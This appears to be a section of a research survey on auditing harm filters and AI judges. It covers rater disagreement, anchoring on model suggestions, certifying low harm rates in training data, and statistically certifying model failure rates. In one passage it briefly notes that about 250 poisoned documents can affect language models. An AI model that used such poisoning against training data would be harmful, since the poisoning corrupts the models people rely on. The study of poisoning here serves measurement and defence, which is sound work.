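Human labels can be wrong even when readers agree closely, since they may all have misread the policy in the same way. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) suggest in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* that when people agree strongly with one another but a model consistently differs from them, the model may be using a different concept. An auditor who sees this pattern can ask whoever wrote the policy to rule on some of the disputed documents.

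### When there is no single right answer

On some questions, careful readers with the same instructions still disagree. Deas and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Among their three annotators, κ averaged 0.75 on whether a text had features of African American Language, 0.19 on whether it was appropriate for a language model to produce, and −0.02 on whether it reinforced stereotypes.

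The two low figures come from only about 14 texts per pair of annotators. The team wanted personal views and deliberately gave no detailed definitions, so some of the disagreement may have been about what the words meant. Still, the estimate that 24.5% of the AAL texts in C4 reinforce stereotypes depends heavily on these three annotators, and another three might have given a very different number.

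Raters' beliefs can shift labels in a consistent direction. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Maarten Sap and colleagues compared toxicity ratings with the raters' identities and views. White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found tweets in African American English, but more conservative raters tended to rate such posts as more racist. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the same work also found that raters who expressed more racist beliefs in a questionnaire tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English. A racially balanced panel can therefore still give skewed labels.

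When readers disagree, the estimate also depends on how the auditor combines their labels. Suppose everyone would call 1% of a corpus harmful, a fifth of readers would call another 10% harmful, and nobody would object to the rest. If one random person reads each sampled document, the expected estimate is 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3%. If three people read each document and the majority decides, it is about 2%, and with five people it is about 1.6%. If the whole population voted on every document, it would be 1%. Each figure is correct for a different question, so a corrected estimate means little unless the audit states how many people read each document and how the auditor combined their labels.

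Human labels can also mislead when the form allows only one answer. As Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, a reader who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable must still pick one. If 30% of readers find a comment clearly toxic, 40% find it clearly not toxic, and 30% would accept either label, the share who vote "toxic" could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The paper proves that these votes can't show how many readers would have accepted both labels, even if nobody makes careless mistakes. Adding a "maybe" option, and telling readers to use it whenever both labels seem reasonable, solves this problem.

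Guerdan and colleagues used Civil Comments, a public set of online comments with toxicity ratings. The data do not record how many of the raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic." When the researchers assumed that 5% of them would have, instead of none, the estimated share of toxic comments doubled.

The best choice of judge also depended on this assumption. Of five language models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed most often with the majority of human ratings. But if 30% of those people would also have accepted "toxic," Sonnet would match the raters' decisions about which comments to block only 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small.

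Guerdan and colleagues conclude that these problems cast doubt on PPI's reliability. PPI still gives an unbiased estimate of the average answer to the question that readers saw, but it is a mistake to treat that average as the share of toxic comments. In the team's simulations, careless errors had a fairly small effect on which judge came out best but a substantial effect on estimated prevalence, so these errors matter more to an auditor than to a developer choosing a judge.

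Disagreement among people can also make a model seem fit to replace them. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied models used as judges on three software engineering tasks, such as rating how well a message explains a change to a program. Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with the median of several human ratings to the agreement between individual people. That favors the judge, because a median is less noisy than one person's rating. When He and colleagues scored each person against the median of the other raters, the best judges from the original studies did worse than people overall on all three tasks. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better than those judges.

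Choosing items because human raters disagreed on them automatically lowers the raters' measured agreement. This can make an AI judge seem better than people on the most disputed items, as some judges had. When a person took the judge's place on disputed summaries of code, that person appeared to have the same advantage over the other raters.

### When readers see the model's answer first

Some labeling tools show readers a model's suggested label before they decide. Schroeder and colleagues tested how this affects readers' labels in a study of 410 people. In the main experiment, groups of five labeled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid and vaccines, using a list of 20 themes. The majority labels from unaided groups had a 40% overlap with GPT-4's. For groups that saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. GPT-4's own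 labels stayed the same, but its F1 score was 0.47 when measured against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

The suggestions also shifted prevalence estimates. Unaided readers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts, while readers who saw suggestions found it in 19. The suggestions made readers more confident but not faster. The experiment had no independent set of correct answers, so some of the changes may have been improvements.

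In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors themselves, so they knew the correct answers. Participants caught 82% of the errors that resembled typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the written definition. Many of a harm filter's mistakes are probably of this last type. People with a favorable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment does not show how many errors people would have made without them.

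Earlier evidence is mixed. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reports that students corrected many of a model's wrong suggestions. *The LLM Effect* (2024) describes annotators who questioned a model's labels at first but grew more comfortable with them over time.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, makes human errors correlate with the model's. Suppose readers in the running example see the filter's label, accept half of its mistakes and make no others. The corrected estimate then moves halfway from the true prevalence to the flagged share, from 2% to 3.3%. The filter's measured precision rises from 35% to 68%, and its measured sensitivity from 80% to 94%. Its correlation with the human labels rises from 0.52 to 0.79, so PPI++ appears to need 62% fewer labels instead of 27% fewer, even though the audit's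 estimate is less accurate.

Suggestions from a different model may not avoid the problem. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 70B had an F1 score of 0.44 against the unaided human labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. Readers who follow one model's suggestions may therefore also agree more with another model's labels.

Projects differ in when they show reviewers a model's labels. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a tool that shows reviewers the model's candidate labels while they build the reference set for testing judges. To discourage automatic acceptance, the tool makes reviewers select a label rather than just approve the suggestion. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators see the model's output only after making their own judgment. For an audit, showing the output afterward is safer because the auditor then has a label that the model could not have influenced.

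### When the classifier, the corpus or the policy changes

Even accurate labels go out of date, and what the auditor has to redo depends on what has changed.

| What changed | Are the old human labels still usable? | What the auditor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier version, prompt or cutoff | Yes | Run the new version on the labeled documents |
| Web crawl | Only for the old crawl | Label a random sample of the new crawl |
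| Policy | Not where the definition has changed | Relabel the documents under the new policy |

A policy change is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the filter's output. If the developer widens the definition of harm to cover another 50,000 documents, the prevalence rises to 2.5%. The filter still flags 4.54% of the corpus, so the old correction still gives 2%. A new crawl often changes the flagged share, but the auditor can't tell from this alone whether harmful documents have become more common or the filter has become less accurate.

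Two classifiers can seem interchangeable if they are about equally accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) tested what happens when an evaluator replaces one judge with another. The judges were four sizes of the open model Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. On three datasets they chose the better of two answers, and on a fourth they graded single answers.

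Only two of 18 comparisons between neighboring versions showed a reliable difference in accuracy, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult pairs, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax upgrade made a reliable difference. The largest Qwen3 model was far more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar (68% against 46%) but not on PandaLM, a broader set (77% against 78%). Stronger judges were less biased, but the newest MiniMax model still changed 15% of its LLMBar verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

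The old correction can fail even if the new classifier is equally accurate, because the new one may have a different balance of misses and false alarms. Suppose a new filter misses 100,000 harmful documents instead of 40,000, but wrongly flags 234,000 harmless ones instead of 294,000. Both filters make 334,000 mistakes, but the new one flags only 3.34% of the corpus, so the old correction of −2.54 points gives a prevalence of 0.8% instead of 2%.

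A repeat audit therefore needs a record of the previous one. The record should include the sampled documents and their chances of selection, each reader's labels, the wording of the policy, and the classifier's exact version, prompt and cutoff. Yang and colleagues also recommend keeping a judge's raw output and logging how often the software fails to extract a verdict from it.

They learned this from one of their own experiments, in which pairs of judges debated their verdicts. When the software could not read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points between the first round and the last, but the team had not logged these failures, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

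Readers' standards can drift too. The auditor can check for this by mixing some documents from the old sample into the new batch without telling the readers. If the readers now label the old documents differently under the same policy, part of any change in estimated prevalence comes from them rather than the corpus.

The new sample must also be large enough to detect a change. In the running example, two separate audits with 2,000 labels each have margins of about ±0.5 points, and the difference between their estimates has a margin of about ±0.75 points. Audits of this size would usually miss a rise in prevalence from 2% to 2.5%. Each would need nearly 10,000 labels to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

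## Can a training dataset be certified?

A certificate is a statement that a rate is below a set limit, issued using a procedure whose chance of false certification is known. Whether an auditor can issue one for a training dataset depends on the claim. The table shows how many randomly chosen documents people would have to read to support each of four claims about a filtered dataset of about 10 million documents. The counts are for a 5% chance of false certification and readers who make no mistakes.

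| Claim | Labels needed, all of them harmless |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.1% of the documents are harmful | about 3,000 |
| The filter, which caught 1,800 harmful documents, has a sensitivity of at least 90% | about 150,000 |
| Less than 0.1% of the documents are harmful in each of 200 groups | about 1.7 million |
| No harmful document remains | about 9.5 million |

### From a low rate to none at all

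The 3,000 labels for the overall limit follow from the rule of three, which applies when the sample contains no harmful documents. If it does contain some, the number of labels needed depends on how far the true rate is below the limit. In the running example, 0.42% of the kept documents are harmful. To certify a limit of 1%, an auditor can read 1,500 documents and pass the dataset if at most eight are harmful, which will happen about 82% of the time. For a similar chance of certifying a limit of 0.5%, the auditor needs about 44,000 labels.

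A low prevalence does not show that the filter works. If only 0.02% of a raw corpus is harmful, the corpus meets a limit of 0.1% without a filter. To certify the filter's sensitivity, the auditor has to compare what the filter missed with what it caught, which takes more labels when the harm is rarer. A filter that caught 1,800 harmful documents has a sensitivity of at least 90% only if it missed no more than 200. Ruling out more than 200 misses among 10 million documents takes about 150,000 clean labels. If the filter had caught 160,000, as in the running example, the same claim would allow about 17,800 misses and require only 1,600 clean labels.

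Sampling cannot realistically show that no harmful documents remain in a dataset. If one is left, a random sample that covers half the dataset has a 50% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, people would have to read 95% of the dataset. A classifier cannot replace human readers here, because it may misclassify the last harmful document.

### A limit for every language and category

A dataset can meet an overall limit even if a small part of it has a high rate. Suppose a developer wants the 0.1% limit to hold in ten categories of website, such as forums and news sites, in each of 20 languages, which makes 200 separate claims. If all 200 groups were exactly at the limit and each claim had a 5% chance of error, about ten groups would wrongly pass.

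To keep the total chance of any wrong statement at 5%, the auditor can divide it equally, which leaves 0.025% for each group. The sample size *n* for a group then has to satisfy

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.00025,

which gives about 8,300 clean labels per group and 1.7 million in total. The stricter error rate accounts for less of this than the number of groups. Even at 3,000 labels each, 200 groups would need 600,000.

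The total is much lower if the ten categories are kinds of harm instead of kinds of website. A reader can then check each document for all ten, so the auditor needs only one sample per language, or about 166,000 documents altogether.

As with a single limit, good data can still fail. If the true rate of harmful documents is 0.01% in every group, a sample of 8,300 contains no harmful documents only 44% of the time, so about 113 of the 200 groups would fail. More groups would pass if the test used larger samples and allowed a few harmful documents in each.

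Another method is to put the groups in a fixed order before seeing any labels, test each with the full 5% chance of error, and stop at the first failure. The overall chance of a false certificate stays at 5%, because the auditor can issue a false certificate only if the first group that exceeds the limit passes its test. Each group needs only 3,000 clean labels, but one unlucky sample ends the process. If the true rate is 0.01% in every group, each test has a 74% chance of passing, so the auditor would certify about three groups on average before stopping. The method suits a short list of claims with a natural order better than 200 unrelated ones.

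### Why a changed filter needs a new sample

Suppose that 0.2% of the kept documents are harmful, and a sample of 3,000 contains six of them. The developer studies the six and adds rules that remove them and a few similar documents. If the auditor then applies the new filter to the old sample, the remaining 2,994 documents are all labeled clean, which seems to certify a limit of 0.1%, but the rate in the rest of the dataset is still close to 0.2%.

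The labels are still correct, but the developer used them to choose the rules, so the sample is now cleaner than the data it is supposed to represent. The same thing happens, less visibly, when a developer tries 20 cutoffs on one sample and reports the best.

If the developer used the labels to change the filter, the auditor needs a new random sample of the documents that the changed filter keeps. An alternative is to split the labels at the start, use one part to improve the filter and leave the other untouched until the filter is final. If the developer changed the filter without looking at the labels, those labels remain usable for documents that both versions keep, and the auditor has to sample only the documents that the new version keeps but the old one removed.

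### Report cards, certificates and the law

Developers publish little that would allow such a check. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several makers of leading models had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but that none had said precisely what they removed or how they judged the filter.

The "Data Safety Report Card" that Maini and colleagues proposed in 2025 would make more of this public, but it does not certify a dataset, because its classifier grades and phrase counts come without human labels or a margin of error.

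The grades are a weak basis for a precise claim. The team's combined classifier found 75% of the documents that GPT-4o-mini had graded 3 or higher on the scale from 0 to 5. Its F1 score, averaged over the six grades, was only 0.36, so the chart of grades may be far off even when compared with GPT-4o-mini's own grades. The phrase list covers 14 categories of harm, with about 50 phrases in most of them. The list for suicide and self-harm includes "suicide hotline" and "give up", and the one for weapons includes "nuclear fission". A page that offers help can therefore raise the count, and the count misses harmful instructions that use none of the listed phrases. A developer could add a certificate to the card by having people label a random sample and stating the resulting upper limit on the share of harmful documents.

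Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, issued certificates of this kind for data used to train simulated robots. Each dataset consists of recorded episodes, and an episode is unsafe if its total cost, a penalty for unsafe behavior, exceeds a budget. The method works as follows:

1. A model scores every episode for safety.
2. A labeler marks 200 random episodes as safe or unsafe.
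3. The procedure takes the 15% of episodes with the highest scores and tests whether more than 25% of them could be unsafe.
4. If they pass, it tests the top 20%, then the top 25%, and so on up to 70%. It stops at the first failure and certifies the last selection that passed.
5. If even the top 15% fail, it issues no certificate.

Each test has at most a 10% chance of wrongly passing a selection, and the fixed order keeps the overall chance of a false certificate at 10%. On one task, this procedure issued a certificate in 65% of simulated draws of the labels, compared with 30% for a procedure that divided the 10% equally among the 12 cutoffs.

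With 200 labels, the method certified data for four of the 15 main tasks, and for none at a limit of 5% unsafe episodes. It certified so few because only about 30 of the 200 labels fall among the top 15% of episodes. The method can certify a limit of 25% only if at most four of the 30 are unsafe. Even 30 safe episodes are not enough to certify a limit of 5%, because a selection with 5% unsafe episodes would produce that result about 21% of the time.

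The team then repeated the draw thousands of times on 14 tasks, including five from a second benchmark. With 50 labels, no task received a certificate in at least half of the draws. One task did with 100 labels, two with 200, and four with 400. For six tasks, no number of labels would have helped, because no cutoff brought the unsafe share below 25%. For the tasks that could pass, halving the gap between the limit and the lowest achievable unsafe share roughly tripled the number of labels needed.

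A procedure with a 10% chance of error can still issue mostly false certificates. On one task, where even the best selection was slightly over the limit, 283 of 6,000 draws led to a certificate, all of them false. This is within the guarantee, because less than 5% of the draws led to a false certificate. On the task that passed 65% of the time, only 7% of the certificates were false. A certificate is more trustworthy if the data would usually pass. Haroon and Fleming recommend reporting an estimate of that pass rate, which an auditor can calculate from the same labels.

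In one variant of the experiment, 100 of the 200 labels were used to train the scoring model and the other 100 to certify the selection. This worked in 9% of runs, compared with 11% for the main method, which trained its scoring model on separate comparisons of short clips. All the labels came from the benchmark's own cost function, so human error did not affect them. The 25% limit is also 250 times as loose as a limit of 0.1%.

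The law does not currently set a general error limit for training data. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", but it specifies no sample size or maximum error rate. For general-purpose models, Article 53 requires a public summary of the training content but also sets no error limit. The 2024 international standard ISO/IEC 5259-2 defines measures of data quality and leaves the targets to each organization. Criminal law can be stricter. Many countries ban the possession of child sexual abuse images, which amounts to a limit of zero, and no random sample can show that a dataset meets that limit.

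### Does a low rate mean low harm?

A certificate covers the data, not the model trained on them. The best evidence that filtering can change a model comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without their biology filter. The filtered models did about as well on general tests but scored no better than chance on one of the tests of knowledge related to biological weapons. The effect largely persisted after further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics. However, the filtered models could still answer such questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Because nobody knows how many harmful web pages the filter missed, the result does not show how low the rate of remaining harmful pages has to be for filtering to have this effect.

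In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents the filter missed. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. The filter's effect shrank quickly when it missed even a few Spanish stories.

They also tested a method that is less sensitive to misses. It reserves some of the model's parameters for text labeled as unwanted and deletes them after training. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was not labeled as unwanted. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1 million tokens of it. The method also made the model somewhat worse at English. The main models in this test had only 64 million parameters, and a language may be easier to learn from a few documents than how to build a weapon.

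The benefit of filtering can also disappear after training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most strongly medical documents, which contained 20% of all tokens, from FineWeb-Edu and trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on the rest. The largest filtered model needed further training on only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. When the researchers also trained the model during pretraining to predict some of the removed documents badly, it needed 2.09 million tokens.

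These amounts are far below the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' test, but the models, topics and measures all differ. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the accuracy of their classifier, so the experiment cannot show how much the missed documents contributed. They also used the same classifier to select some of the test documents and warn that the two selections "may share blind spots". They reduced this problem by also using separate medical papers and exam questions.

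For some threats, the number of malicious documents matters more than their share of the dataset. Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents could affect models of several sizes. Ruling out 250 malicious documents takes about 120,000 clean labels in a dataset of 10 million documents and about 12 million in a dataset of a billion. A fixed percentage limit therefore gives less protection against such an attack as the dataset grows.

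For ordinary unsafe images, the share seems to matter more. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with different numbers of unsafe images, then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to elicit unsafe images.

| Training images | Unsafe training images | Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
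| about 7.9 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,000 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 8.6 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |

When two datasets each contained 96,000 unsafe images, the model trained on the smaller dataset produced more unsafe outputs. Dataset size made little difference when the share of unsafe images was the same, although a much smaller set of 100,000 images did somewhat worse. On harmless prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe regardless of the training data.

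Raising the share of unsafe images in the training data from 0% to 1.2% added 4 percentage points to the share of unsafe outputs, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than 1. A dataset certified to contain at most 1% unsafe images could therefore retain much of the effect. The overall share also doesn't reflect differences between categories. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original dataset but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 added points, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8.

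After Friedrich and colleagues removed every training image that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the model's outputs were still unsafe. The researchers suggest that the model can combine harmless elements into an unsafe image. Further training on a small set of images that all four classifiers rated safe raised the 0% model's share of unsafe outputs from 16.6% to 25.3%.

Four classifiers supplied the safety labels in this study, and one of them both sorted the training images and produced the main results. The other three ranked the main models in the same order, which supports the trend. But if all four miss some kind of unsafe image, neither the measured contamination nor the measured harm would include it.

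A model trained on cleaner data can behave worse. Maini and colleagues trained one language model on all their data and another only on the documents graded safest. After both had gone through safety training and further training on math problems, the model trained on the safest documents complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the other. The team attributes this to the model never having seen unsafe text and so not having learned how to respond to it. When they added rewritten versions of harmful pages, examples of refusals and texts on ethics to the training data, compliance fell to 20.0%.

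Haroon and Fleming saw a similar gap in their simulated robots. For one task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, well within the 25% limit, but the robot trained on them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Training on data with no unsafe episodes still produced robots that exceeded the budget on three of 20 tasks. The researchers therefore also tested the trained robots directly.

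## Can an evaluation scored by AI judges be certified?

Testing a model directly means checking its outputs, which can be as numerous as its training documents, so evaluators often have an AI judge decide which outputs are failures. A certificate would state that the model's failure rate, as people would measure it, is below a set limit. The judge's verdicts can support this if people label enough outputs to show how often the judge is wrong. But when failures are rare, the verdicts often help little, and one way of using them makes certification harder.

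### From a failure limit to a flagged share

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe a test that presumes the model fails too often and certifies it only if the data make this unlikely. People label a small random sample of outputs. The judge labels the same outputs and a much larger set. The evaluator then proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate the judge's sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f* from the outputs that people labeled.
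2. Translate the limit on the failure rate, *α*, into the share of outputs the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the limit. This share is *w*₀ = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*α*.
3. Lower *w*₀ to allow for chance.
4. Certify the model if the judge flags a smaller share of the large set than this lowered threshold.

For a 5% chance of a false certificate, the threshold is

*w*₀ − 1.645 × √(*w*₀(1 − *w*₀)/*N* + *α*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *α*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀),

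where *N* is the number of outputs in the large set, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable outputs in the human-labeled sample. The first term under the root covers luck in the large set, and the other two cover uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 5%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80%, has a false positive rate of 10%, and has labeled 10,000 outputs. People have labeled 1,000, of which 50 are failures, the number expected from a model exactly at the limit. The judge would flag 13.5% of the outputs from a model at the limit. The allowance for chance is 1.7 percentage points, so the flagged share must fall below 11.8%. By the Rogan–Gladen formula, this corresponds to a failure rate of (0.118 − 0.10)/0.70, or 2.6%.

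The table compares this test with three others at the same limit. The last column gives the chance that each would certify a model that fails 3% of the time.

| Test | Highest estimated failure rate that passes | Chance that a model with a 3% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' test | 2.6% | 38% |
| 1,000 human labels alone | 3.9% | 94% |
| PPI++ with the same data | 4.0% | 97% |
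| Judge with known error rates | 4.2% | over 99% |

An evaluator who ignored the judge would therefore certify this model far more often. This happens because, as with the Rogan–Gladen correction in a corpus with few harmful documents, chance errors in the measured false positive rate outweigh what the judge adds. Even judging an unlimited number of outputs would raise the passing rate only from 2.6% to 2.7%.

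Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when their test is more likely than human labels alone to certify an acceptable model. If *R* is the model's true failure rate and both samples are large, the judge must satisfy

(*s* − *f*)² > (*α*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*R* + (1 − *α*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *R*)) / (*R*(1 − *R*)).

For a model close to the limit in the example, the left side is 0.49 and the right side is 1.97. With the same sensitivity, the judge would need a false positive rate below about 2.2%.

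PPI++ avoids most of this problem, but it also gains little here. The judge misjudges 10.5% of outputs, about twice the model's failure rate. The correction could therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, and it actually reduces it by about a fifth. Feng and colleagues accept that their test is often less powerful than PPI because their test shows which of the judge's error rates is the obstacle.

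### Results on toxic comments and unsafe answers

Feng and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets with human labels, repeating each experiment 1,000 times with new samples. On Jigsaw, a set of online comments, and Hate Speech Offensive, a set of tweets, they certified small language models that had to detect toxic comments or hate speech, counting each wrong classification as a failure. On SafeRLHF, they certified the answers of Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, counting each unsafe answer as a failure.

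On the two classification datasets, the chance of a false certificate stayed at about the intended 5%. With capable judges, the test certified acceptable models considerably more often than human labels alone did. PPI usually did better still, especially with poor judges. A judge with known error rates did best on all three datasets, and the team calls the difference between its results and the test's the "oracle gap". The gap exists because the test has to estimate the error rates, and more human labels would narrow it.

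The models in these experiments were small and are now old, with classifiers of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and a largest judge of 70 billion. More importantly, one of the classifiers misclassified 41% of the tweets. When failures are that common, the judge's false positives matter much less than they do under a 5% limit, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a model that rarely fails can be certified.

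### Is the guarantee exact?

*Noisy but Valid* claims in its abstract to control false certificates in finite samples, but its theorem is weaker. The theorem limits the chance of a false certificate to 5% plus an error term, which shrinks as the square roots of *N*, *m*₁ and *m*₀ grow. The error term arises because the threshold treats the estimates as normally distributed. With 50 failures, 1/√*m*₁ is 0.14, and the constant that multiplies it is unspecified, so the theorem can't rule out a false certificate rate well above 5%.

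The approximation can fail badly when the human-labeled sample contains few failures. Suppose a judge catches 70% of failures and never flags an acceptable output, and the sample contains five failures. The judge will catch all five 17% of the time (0.7⁵). When it does, the formula uses a sensitivity of 100%, with no uncertainty, and gives a threshold of 4.6% for a limit of 5% and 10,000 judged outputs. A model that fails 6% of the time would have about 4.2% of its outputs flagged, so it would nearly always pass. The overall chance of a false certificate is therefore about 17%, more than three times the intended rate.

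An appendix describes a case in which the classifier was wrongly certified on the tweets, using a sample of 25 human labels. Its true error rate was 41%, above the 30% limit. The judge had objected to 9 of the 17 correct classifications in the sample, so its estimated false positive rate was 53%, compared with 0%, 8% and 16% in three other samples of 25. The high estimate made most of the judge's objections look like false alarms, so the classifier passed. The classifier's eight errors in the sample, or 32%, would have been enough to refuse the certificate.

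Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for very small samples or rare failures, and suggest using exact binomial limits instead. These make the test harder to pass when three quantities are uncertain. If an evaluator in the worked case divided the allowed 5% chance of error equally among exact limits for the flagged share, the sensitivity and the false positive rate, the model would pass only with an estimated failure rate below half a percent. With the human labels alone, the exact and approximate tests have the same cutoff, passing a model with at most 38 failures in 1,000.

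### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

An evaluator who already knows something about the judge can narrow the oracle gap by ruling out implausible error rates. Feng and colleagues tried this with bounds as tight as 1% on either side of the true rates. The bounds helped most with fewer than 50 human labels, but they could set such bounds only because they knew the true rates.

Wrong bounds can invalidate the certificate. In the worked case, an evaluator who treated the judge's 80% sensitivity and 10% false positive rate as known would set the threshold at 12.9%. If the false positive rate were really 8%, the judge would flag 12.3% of outputs from a model that fails 6% of the time, and that model would pass about 97% of the time.

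In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) instead take the bounds from the human-labeled sample. They compute a 75% interval for each of the judge's error rates, which in the worked case would run from roughly 72% to 85% for sensitivity and from 9% to 11% for the false positive rate. They then search those intervals for the combination of failure rate and error rates that best explains all the labels. This reduces random error but introduces a small bias.

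On Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, the method lowered the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and set separate bounds for each group lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

These estimates are better on average, but certification requires a limit on the chance of error, which they don't provide. Shen and colleagues' theory covers fixed error rates chosen in advance, whereas their experiments use intervals computed from the same labels as the estimate. The theory does show that when 5% of outputs are failures, a small error in the assumed false positive rate biases the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity. Having people and the judge label more outputs doesn't remove this bias.

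### Why a comparison needs labels for each model

A judge's error rates depend on which model's answers it is judging. One model may write in a style that the judge tends to mark down, or make the same mistakes the judge would make. An evaluator who measures the error rates on one model's answers and applies them to another's can therefore reach a wrong conclusion even with unlimited data.

Suppose models A and B both fail 5% of the time, and the judge catches 80% of each model's failures. Its false positive rate is 10% for A and 12% for B, so it flags 13.5% of A's outputs and 15.4% of B's. With A's error rates applied to both, the false positive rate cancels out of the comparison, and the estimated gap is

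(0.154 − 0.135)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.027.

Model B appears to fail 2.7 percentage points more often than A. With 10,000 judged outputs from each model, the margin for chance in the flagged shares is only about 1.4 points, which would seem to rule out a tie. Dividing by *s* − *f* makes the error larger, and it would be larger still for a judge with a smaller *s* − *f*.

A certificate can fail in the same way. If the evaluator measured the judge's error rates on model B and used them to certify model A, the threshold would be about 13.6%. Model A, which is exactly at the limit, would then pass about half the time instead of 5% of the time.

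Fiedler's biology test, described earlier, is a real case. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges' uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting with shared error rates widened the false gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the intervals excluded a tie.

Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but made the Rogan–Gladen intervals too wide to be useful. For one judge, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with labels for each model put Gemma ahead by 13 to 15 points, but most of its intervals missed the true gap.

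Checking whether the judge's error rates differ between models is sensible but not sufficient. On math questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in *s* − *f*, and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, again with intervals that excluded a tie. In the example with A and B, 1,000 human labels for each model would give a margin of about ±2.8 points on the gap between the judge's false positive rates, which would usually be too wide to detect the 2-point gap that causes the problem. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and weakening the claim when those rates are poor or unstable.

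### How high agreement can produce false findings

Researchers often report that an AI judge agrees well with people and then run ordinary statistical tests on its scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tests this practice and a set of corrections in simulations. It also introduces evalstats, a free software package with PPI versions of nine common tests for differences between groups.

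In about 3.68 million simulated trials with no real difference between the groups, the corrected tests had a false positive rate close to the intended 5%. Tests on uncorrected scores often produced far more false positives. The trials varied the judge's bias and noise, the number of human labels and the type of score.

For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk from uncorrected scores was highest when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge makes a small bias easy to detect. If it scores one group's answers slightly too high, an ordinary test finds a difference that a noisier judge might hide. With two labels, higher agreement did lower the risk, but the false positive rate could still be about 37% at a Cohen's κ of 0.81.

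Arawjo also reproduced the problem with 860 real student essays on four topics. Trained raters' scores showed no significant difference between the topics, but an average of six language models' scores did. Under an ordinary test, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2 times in 10,000. The judges' agreement with people, a weighted κ of 0.66, would have reassured most reviewers. With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test found no significant difference. Across 300 random selections of essays for people to label, it wrongly reported a difference 5% of the time.

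The package doesn't report judge-corrected statistics for groups with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 per group. These minimums are for comparing average scores and are far too low for certifying a low failure rate. Without a judge, certifying that the failure rate is below 5% takes at least 59 human-labeled outputs, all labeled acceptable.

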